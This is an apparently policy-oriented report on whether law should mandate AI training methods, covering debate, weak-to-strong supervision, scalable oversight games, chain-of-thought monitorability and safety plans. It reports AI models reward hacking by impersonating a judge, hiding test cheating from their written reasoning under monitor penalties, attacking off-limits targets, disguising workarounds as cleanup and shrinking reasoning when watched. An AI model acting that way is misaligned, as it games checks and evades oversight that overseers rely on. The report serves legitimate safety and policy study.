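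An inspector could easily read the principles, but they don't guarantee how the model will behave. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the method makes models much less harmful but also less helpful, and can badly damage smaller models. Thomson is a model trained on a public constitution, and its developers' paper, *Thomson* (2026), calls alignment to that constitution "an aspiration rather than a solved problem".

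*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how AI feedback can go wrong. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. As training continued, the rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. An inspector who checked only that a second model had scored every answer would not have detected the problem.

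### Debate

Debate adds a model that is rewarded for exposing errors. In the version Kenton and colleagues used, one model answers a question, a critic argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides. The first model gets a higher reward if the judge accepts its answer, and the critic does if the judge rejects it. Researchers hope that false answers are harder to defend than true ones against such a critic.

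Early tests of debate gave mixed results, according to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that when debaters lacked this advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who simply answered the question.

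Most of those studies asked whether a debate helps the judge on the spot. Kenton and colleagues instead used debates to train a model. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under plain AI feedback and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The more useful result was that accuracy stayed near its peak when the researchers kept training. Without the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so it needs a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment. Debate training even worked on a model that the researchers had instructed to answer wrongly, because the rewards taught it to ignore the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test, and left models that had learned to misbehave for future work.

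The benefit of training by debate depended on details that a statute could easily get wrong. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think training by debate will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the models. In preliminary experiments, debate did no better than plain AI feedback when the critic did not train alongside the main model or when the judge could declare a draw.

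Whether debate helps also depends on which models take part. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, debate reduced the share of incorrect answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's view as testimony instead of checking it as a claim. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they weakened the judge, so a law could not set one number of rounds that suits every judge.

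Carro and colleagues asked human judges to choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while listening to a single adviser, the researchers' stand-in for human feedback, did not help. The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance. Developers have to rely on AI judges for most of training because people can't read millions of debates.

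Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could sway a debate's verdict. They gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits, and rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, flawed logic or an early claim that anchors the reader. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have less effect. But reinforcement learning also selects for effective tricks, because it strengthens whatever wins.

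### Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor

Another approach relies on a strong model learning the intended task even when its supervisor makes mistakes. A weak model labels a set of examples, and the developer trains the strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The strong model may already be able to do the task from pretraining, so imperfect labels can be enough to get it to do what the developer wants.

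Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 75% of the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the original 2023 experiment used a GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4-level student, and that the student recovered a substantial fraction of the gap.

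Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much stronger result on predicting which chat answers are better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked for another five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. The agents' best method recovered 94% on mathematics but only 47% on programming, and their second-best made programming results worse.

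Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they report a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, and they tried only one idea. A law requiring the method based on the small-model results would have forced companies to adopt something that hadn't yet worked on a production model.

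*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that when conditions change, weak labels that are confidently wrong can completely derail a student's learning. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure of cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is unsure. A supervisor is least likely to notice deception in those cases.

### Supervising a much stronger model

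Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how supervision weakens as the gap in ability grows. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Elo ratings come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

or about 9%. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11. The researchers then had models of different ability play four games.

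| Game | What the supervised model tries to do | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role while secretly eliminating villagers | Work out with the other villagers who it is, and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade the judge of its assigned answer, true or false | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Put a hidden fault in a working program | Flag the program as suspicious | 10.0% |
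| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Stop it, with a third model as referee | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is by far the highest, but a judge could get 50% by tossing a coin, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

These rates are calculated from lines fitted to the games, and they assume the best arrangement of a chain of supervisors. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, the chain would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵).

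If a law specified which model must act as supervisor, the gap in ability between that model and newer ones would widen. Suppose the law approves a judge rated 100 points below the best current model. If each new generation gains 100 points, the gap reaches 400 after three generations. The law could instead require a judge from the developer's latest trusted generation, but the method itself might still become less effective as models improve. In the debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, which is promising. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than supervisors did, so supervision would get worse even if both sides' general ability rose at the same rate.

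Engels and colleagues tested simplified games, and told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they were better at hiding the ones that did. A legislature shouldn't treat 51.7% or 9.4% as a forecast for a real company, but the study gives good reason to doubt that a method will stay as effective when the model it supervises improves.

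### The safety argument that debate would need to support

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one in this paper rests on four claims and concerns an AI agent that does research for its developer in an offline data centre and could sabotage the results.

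One assumption is that training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can. A model could prevent this by never trying certain strategies, so training can't reward them. For example, it might never raise a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out, which they call a major gap. Kenton and colleagues later found that their debaters' win rates roughly settled after about 40% of training. This is mildly reassuring, but win rates might also settle if a model was holding back a strategy.

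The developer must also show that honesty is the best way to win the debate. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new form of debate would defeat this tactic, but that form works only if small changes in the probabilities given to each step of an argument don't change the conclusion. They left the evidence for that assumption blank. They also assume that human judges have no large systematic biases, which the detective-story experiment has since given a reason to doubt.

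The remaining claims concern what happens after the first round of training. The model has to stay honest in use, so the developer would keep debating its answers and retraining it. Its occasional errors also must not be able to add up to a disaster. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions before the data centre is reset, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The developer should expect about ten wrong actions and assume that the model chose the ten most harmful. The argument fails if ten such actions could ruin the research or if one could cause a catastrophe.

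Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". A law requiring debate during training would not address two of the four claims, because they depend on how the company uses the model. DO-178C also depends on safety work done outside the standard.

### How quickly could a required method fall behind?

AI agents can now search for training methods much faster than a legislature can revise a rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and answering dangerous requests. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score, and repeated this for up to two days. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that made a model significantly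 worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held on tests the agents had not worked on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

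The contest favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

The work has begun to include larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

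The variety of winning methods matters as much to a drafter as the speed. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers, while nearly all those for power-seeking trained it on preferences between answers. A law that named either technique would suit only one of these faults. The field also moves quickly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an earlier automated system for correcting safety faults in March, only five months before this study, whereas the last revision of DO-178C took more than six years.

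However, a higher score on a public test doesn't make an older method obsolete. In this study, deception meant that the model, under pressure, stated something it knew to be false, which is easier to test for than a false report about a week of programming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and so produce false confidence. A legislature that keeps changing its rule to follow the newest result could require a method based on such an error.

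### The case for requiring a method anyway

The best reason to require an imperfect method is competition. Debate training takes more steps to reach its best accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues had to devote half of each batch to training the critic. Keeping the critic as a separate model would double the memory needed. If only one company uses debate training, it may release its model later than its rivals. A law requiring the method would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

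Supporters can also argue that a method need not be certain to work before it is required. A method with a 60% chance of cutting deception by a fifth, and otherwise no effect, would cut it by 12% on average, which may be well worth a modest cost. Congress acted on incomplete evidence in 1962 when it required all drug companies to adopt the practices of the better ones.

But few companies would do nothing without the law. If a company would have spent the same money on a method that cuts deception by 30%, the law makes its model worse. A required method can also give false reassurance, because officials and customers may take compliance as proof of safety. The case for a legal minimum is therefore strongest for a cheap precaution that careful developers already take and careless ones skip. Debate is expensive, and its benefits on the hardest tasks are still unknown.

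### A draft debate clause

The rule on debates near the start of this report could be written more carefully:

*During reinforcement learning, the developer shall put at least one answer in twenty through a debate, in which a second model argues that the answer is wrong. A judge shall read the answer and the argument before scoring the answer, and the score shall determine the reward. The developer shall keep a record of every debate.*

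An inspector could check each part of this from the company's records. A company could also satisfy every part and gain nothing:

| What the company does | Why the debates then achieve little |
|---|---|
| Debates only answers that a program can already check | The judge scores the hardest answers, where deception is most likely to succeed, without hearing any criticism |
| Uses a cheap critic that is no better than the judge | Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in the two pairings where this was true |
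| Keeps the critic fixed while the main model learns | In the preliminary experiments of Kenton and colleagues, this did no better than plain AI feedback |
| Sets no word limit | The critic can win by writing more |
| Limits the critic to ten words | The critic can't explain a subtle error |
| Pays human judges for each debate they finish | Judges have a reason to skim, and rhetoric may sway them |
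| Holds all the debates early, then trains for months with other rewards | Later training may undo the benefit |

A company could make any of these choices in good faith. It might pick a cheap critic to save money, or debate easy answers because they are quicker to process. The figure of one in twenty is also a guess, since Kenton and colleagues used debate throughout training.

The drafter could close each gap by adding another detail, but there is little evidence to support those details. Limits of up to 150 words worked for one judge on mathematics problems. A better judge might make good use of 1,000 words, and a statute that set the limit at 150 would then prevent an improvement.

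A more promising fix is to test whether the debates help. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A regulator could plant 100 wrong answers among correct ones. If the judge catches 60 alone, the rule might require it to catch at least 80 after reading the critic's argument, without rejecting more of the correct answers. That would stop a company from using a useless critic, but only on tasks where the regulator knows the right answer. If a company can catch 80 errors without holding a debate, though, there is little reason to require one by law.

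## Should the law forbid penalising a model's written reasoning?

A design standard can also ban one practice and leave everything else to the developer, as the ban on defeat devices does for engines. In AI training, the best candidate is a ban on penalising what a model writes while it works towards an answer, because such a penalty can teach the model to leave out what its supervisors most need to read. This ban would be cheaper than compulsory debate, and compliance would be much easier to check. But OpenAI's recent models have become harder to monitor even though the company thinks it applied no significant penalty of this kind, so a ban would address only one cause of models becoming harder to monitor.

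### How written reasoning exposes misbehaviour

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it*, compares this to jotting down your working in a maths problem. The model can't skip this text on hard tasks because the text is part of how it reaches the answer.

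Developers have other models read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can settle questions that actions leave open. A model that does badly on a test may act the same way whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the runs where the institute checked whether Astra's reasoning considered which targets were off limits, the reasoning always did, and Astra still often attacked them. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions.

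The text also helps after an accident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a US think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

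### What a penalty teaches

Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. An honest repair passes three times in ten. The model can also cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs, which always passes. The developer has a monitor read the model's written reasoning and subtract 1 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

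| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the model gets no extra reward for leaving its cheating out of its written reasoning. The penalty gives unmentioned cheating the highest reward, so training makes it more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If the developer could detect the cheating in the code itself and subtract 1 for that, both kinds of cheating would score zero and the honest repair would score highest.

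Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI saw this happen in an experiment they published in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model as it learned to program. GPT-4o caught cheating much more effectively than when it saw only the stronger model's actions. The researchers then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the stronger model's reward. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under heavier pressure it kept cheating and stopped writing down that it intended to. The researchers suggested that developers might have to give up the short-term improvement to keep the reasoning readable.

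Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they were concerned about threats such as changes to rewards and new designs in which models reason internally instead of in text.

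### Google's accidental experiment

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had made this mistake by accident in a training run, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

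These percentages don't show whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Suppose both describe the same set of tasks, and the model originally took 1,000 shortcuts, 888 openly and 112 silently. A 61% fall would leave about 346 open ones. If those are 63.6% of the new total, the total is about 544, of which 198 are silent. On these assumptions, the penalty reduced shortcuts by 46% but raised the number of silent ones by 77%. A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have seen only the 61% fall in open shortcuts.

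The run is useful evidence because it happened in a frontier developer's own training and matches what OpenAI had found in its experiment. A legislator can't learn from it how strong a penalty has to be before it does harm, or how often such accidents happen. It also doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, since the simple rewards in the table would have the same effect. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because it had some way of finding them without the model's help. A developer couldn't do the same for deception on work that nobody can check.

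### A voluntary rule

Google says in its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It also urges the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has called preserving readable reasoning one of the few red lines in the industry, according to Kahn.

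No bill in the United States or elsewhere appears to make the restriction binding. Korbak and colleagues addressed their advice to developers and researchers, and Google appealed to its competitors. The case for a minimum standard described in the discussion of debate would still apply to a legal ban, because the ban would require an easy precaution that careful developers already take. It would also protect those developers from a rival that penalises reasoning to get better-looking results sooner.

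### Drafting the ban

A first attempt might read: *A developer shall not reduce a model's reward because of anything in its written reasoning.*

A company could get round a ban on penalties by rewarding reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. Many training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If one answer gets 0 and another gets −1 for mentioning a cheat, the average is −0.5, so the first is 0.5 above it and the second is 0.5 below. If the first instead gets a bonus of 1 and the second gets 0, the average is 0.5 and the differences are the same, so the training is identical.

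The words "because of" would also force the inspector to work out why a reward was low. A better draft controls what the scoring system can read:

*During reinforcement learning, the developer shall calculate every reward without access to the model's written reasoning. It shall not use the content of that reasoning to choose examples for training.*

Without the second sentence, a developer could delete every transcript in which the model mentions cheating and train the next model on the rest. That would discourage the next model from mentioning cheating, much as a penalty would. The developer would still be allowed to delete transcripts in which the code itself shows cheating.

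This draft might forbid some helpful uses of written reasoning in training. In the 2025 experiment, light pressure improved the model's behaviour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to intervene in training to keep reasoning readable, and OpenAI is looking for ways to encourage this without teaching models to hide things. The draft would forbid any such method that rewarded the reasoning directly. The legislature could add a clause similar to the equivalency clauses in other design standards, allowing a developer to apply for an exception if it can show that its method leaves the model at least as easy to monitor.

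Legislators need to decide separately whether developers may reward short reasoning. Developers have a reason to do so because written reasoning costs money to produce. A scorer that only counts words does not assess the content, but a model rewarded for brevity may omit the sentence that would have revealed what it was doing. The current draft forbids scoring by word count if the scorer gets the count from the text. A legislature that wanted to allow this would have to include an explicit exception and accept that some evidence would be lost.

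### Accidents and records

Google's run would have broken this rule by accident. Companies would have less reason to look for accidents and none to publish them if the law punished every one, but little reason to check their code if it excused them all. Drug law offers a middle course by requiring manufacturers to record and justify any departure from procedure. An AI developer could similarly avoid a penalty if it found the error, reported it promptly and dealt with the effects. It might return to a copy of the model saved before the error, which could waste weeks of training, or test whether the model had become harder to monitor.

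To show compliance, the developer would keep every version of its reward code, a log of the text that each scorer received, and a sample of transcripts with their rewards. An inspector could then take 1,000 stored transcripts, replace the reasoning in each with unrelated text, leave the answers as they were, and calculate the rewards again. If the rewards change, the scorer was using the reasoning. If the scorer is itself a model whose scores vary from one run to the next, the inspector would first score each original transcript several times to measure the normal variation.

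An inspector can make this check without measuring honesty or judging whether a model recognised a test. The inspector does need to know that the stored code is the code the company ran, and so should also make unannounced checks during training. OpenAI's "fairly confident" is reasonable for a voluntary statement, but records like these would let an inspector answer yes or no.

### Pressure that a ban can't remove

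A reward for the final answer can also affect the reasoning. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to make its answers sound innocent may begin to write innocent-sounding reasoning too. Training also reinforces everything the model wrote before a well-rewarded answer, including reasoning that the scorer never saw. Mowshowitz suggests this indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is getting harder. A law can't forbid this pressure without forbidding developers to reward answers, which would end most alignment training.

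OpenAI's measurements show that models can gain much more control over their written reasoning without any known penalty on it. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding was reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning when told to probably can't disguise it either. By September this had changed. On reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking altered what it wrote as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

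OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and was still investigating why. Its later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase this control. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They admit that their proxies are imperfect, since a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to deceive.

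### Designs that reason less in text

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, a monitor has nothing to read, whatever rewards were used in training. This is why the design of Astra caused alarm in September 2026. The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its internal results through some of the same layers again before it produces the next word. The model can do more computation at each step, so it has less need to write out its reasoning.

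OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Hashim notes that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, did not deny that Astra uses the technique. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

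It is less clear how much the design contributed to the decline in monitoring. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, questions whether the looped design has anything to do with hidden reasoning. But Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's November study found that some changes in architecture improve this ability, but it did not establish how much they contributed in Astra's case.

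The draft ban would not affect any of this. A legislature could try to limit how much computation a model does between words, but nobody knows what limit would be safe, and the rule would also prevent a saving in computing costs. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that written reasoning will probably stop working as a safeguard within a year. If so, a ban could soon be protecting something that has already failed for other reasons.

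### Requiring a measured result

A performance standard would cover all these causes at once: *On tasks that the regulator sets, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and sees its actions shall score at least 0.7.*

OpenAI already has a suitable score. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it as the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

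To check whether the monitor is right, OpenAI uses tasks on which it can establish the truth separately. In some, it gives the model a hint and asks the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. In others, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In a third kind, a grader can detect whether the model cheated. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an easier check, in which a language model rates how easy the reasoning is to follow and whether it includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. That check can't detect an explanation that is clear and complete but false.

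A score of this kind detected Astra's decline. Averaged across OpenAI's tests, monitors did worse on Astra than on the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they read the reasoning alone or saw the actions as well. Astra's reasoning revealed less mostly because Astra wrote less of it, and sometimes none. On some programming tasks, Astra also described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol had more openly called it a way to bypass a constraint.

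However, the score is easy to manipulate. Longer reasoning generally raises it, so a developer could submit its model at the highest effort setting while most customers use a lower one. A better monitor also raises the score, even if the model hasn't changed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published most of OpenAI's test data in April, which lets outsiders repeat the tests but also lets a developer train on them. The regulator would need to use its own unpublished tasks and specify the monitor and settings.

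A genuine rise in the score can also be misleading. In one test, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures. Astra scored better when the monitor saw only its actions, because it hid the figures less skilfully. If a model rarely misbehaves, there may also be too few bad cases to score. OpenAI doesn't report a result for tests of this kind with fewer than three such cases. The regulator could tell the model to misbehave and evade the monitor, but this would measure what the model can hide when told to, which may differ from what it hides in ordinary use.

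The two rules would treat the same events differently:

| Event | Ban on using reasoning in rewards | Required monitoring score |
|---|---|---|
| A bug lets the scorer read the reasoning | Breach, even if it does no harm | Breach only if the score drops below the limit |
| Rewards for final answers make the reasoning less candid | Allowed | The score should fall |
| A new design needs less written reasoning | Allowed | The score should fall, unless other evidence makes up for it |
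| The developer rewards reasoning that pleases the regulator's monitor | Breach | The score rises |

The last row gives the main reason not to rely on the score alone. A pass mark gives developers a reason to train the reasoning until it satisfies the monitor, and heavy training of that kind taught models to leave things out. A legislature that wants a monitoring score would therefore need the ban as well. It could also weaken the incentive by making a low score trigger closer supervision instead of blocking release.

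The standard should also let developers use other evidence as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI is studying monitors that read a model's internal activity, and "confessions", in which the model reports separately on whether it broke the rules. Mowshowitz noted that even with GPT-6.2 Astra, monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit when it made the promise, so outsiders could not check whether a later model had crossed it.

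## Could the law require a justified safety plan instead of a method or a result?

Regulators can't yet test reliably whether a frontier model is honest, and no training method is good enough to make compulsory. A law could still require each developer to write its own safety plan and show why it should be enough. California's SB 53 already requires part of this. Food regulators have used similar management-based rules since the 1990s, with encouraging but uneven results. How well these rules work depends heavily on the people who review the plans, and it is doubtful whether anyone can yet reliably tell a good AI safety plan from a bad one.

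### Where management-based rules fit

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule should depend on how much it costs the government to measure results and how uniform the industry is. They count an industry as uniform only if most firms work in similar ways and their technology changes little over time.

| | Uniform, stable industry | Varied or fast-changing industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Performance or design standard | Performance standard |
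| **Results costly to measure** | Design standard | Management-based rule |

Food processing belongs in the bottom right cell. Inspectors can't see or smell most dangerous microbes, and fresh food may have to leave the factory before lab results arrive. Factories also differ so much that no single method would suit them all. When the FDA wrote its rules for fruit juice, it said that no two processors used the same source of ingredients or identical facilities.

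Frontier AI belongs in the same cell for a slightly different reason. There are only a few frontier developers and they train models in broadly similar ways, but their methods change from one model to the next, so a company's staff will usually understand its latest training run better than any official could. A planning rule may also lead the company to discover safety improvements, because managers often don't look for them when the search costs money.

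The table shows where performance and design standards work badly, but planning may not work well in those cases either. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when officials can't measure results or name a good method, they may also struggle to recognise good management.

### Making companies plan and follow the plan

A law can require a company to write a plan, follow whatever plan it has, or do both. Coglianese and Lazer use the company's own incentives to work out which of these is necessary. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(*M*) the value of *M* it expects before it starts.

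| | Carrying out the plan pays (*M* > 0) | Carrying it out costs money (*M* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile (E(*M*) > *C*)** | No rule needed | Require the company to follow its plan |
| **Planning looks too expensive (E(*M*) < *C*)** | Require a plan | Require both |

A 1989 Massachusetts law requires factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of factories still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of those projects saved money.

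Requiring companies only to follow the plans they choose to write can backfire. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a review will reveal a way to save $1 million. The review is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will go ahead if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the review will uncover a problem that the regulator would make the company fix for $2 million. The review's expected value becomes

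0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the company is better off not looking. An AI developer would face the same temptation if finding signs of deception in its model obliged it to spend months on retraining. A law that holds developers to their own promises therefore also needs to specify what they must look for, or they will have a reason to promise little.

Deception probably belongs in the bottom right cell. A developer gains from fixing a model that often lies to customers about its work, but gains much less from removing a rare deception that no customer would notice. Coglianese and Lazer think this cell is the most common. It is also the hardest for the regulator, which has to judge both the plan and how well the company carries it out.

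### Evidence from factories and food plants

The best evidence on planning laws comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), which covers just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The study compares how toxic releases changed at plants in those states and at plants elsewhere, and treats only the difference as a possible effect of the laws. Plants covered by the laws reduced their total releases by more, and were more likely to change their processes to create less toxic waste.

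This comparison matters because before-and-after figures can mislead. Massachusetts reported that companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and credited its law with at least part of the fall. But many other New England states without such a law also reduced toxic emissions faster than the national average. Bennear's method removes national trends, but states that chose to pass a law may have differed from the rest in other ways. Another limitation is that the plants reported their own releases.

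Voluntary management systems have a more mixed record. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reviews studies of companies that adopted formal systems for managing their effects on the environment. Most found some improvement, but car assembly plants with such systems polluted as much as those without. British sites with such systems kept better records and trained more staff, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions as sites without them. That result should worry an AI regulator, because inspectors see records and staff training first.

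An earlier paper by Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concludes that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Food safety improved after US meat and poultry plants began to follow management-based rules in the late 1990s. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the share of samples containing salmonella fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The Department of Agriculture had also set limits for salmonella and *E. coli*, so the improvement can't be attributed to planning alone.

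Compliance was still poor. When the department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the plant had not fully analysed its hazards, the step on which the rest of the plan depends. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself, so they could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

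The FDA visited each fish processor only once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so inspectors could review only the company's paperwork.

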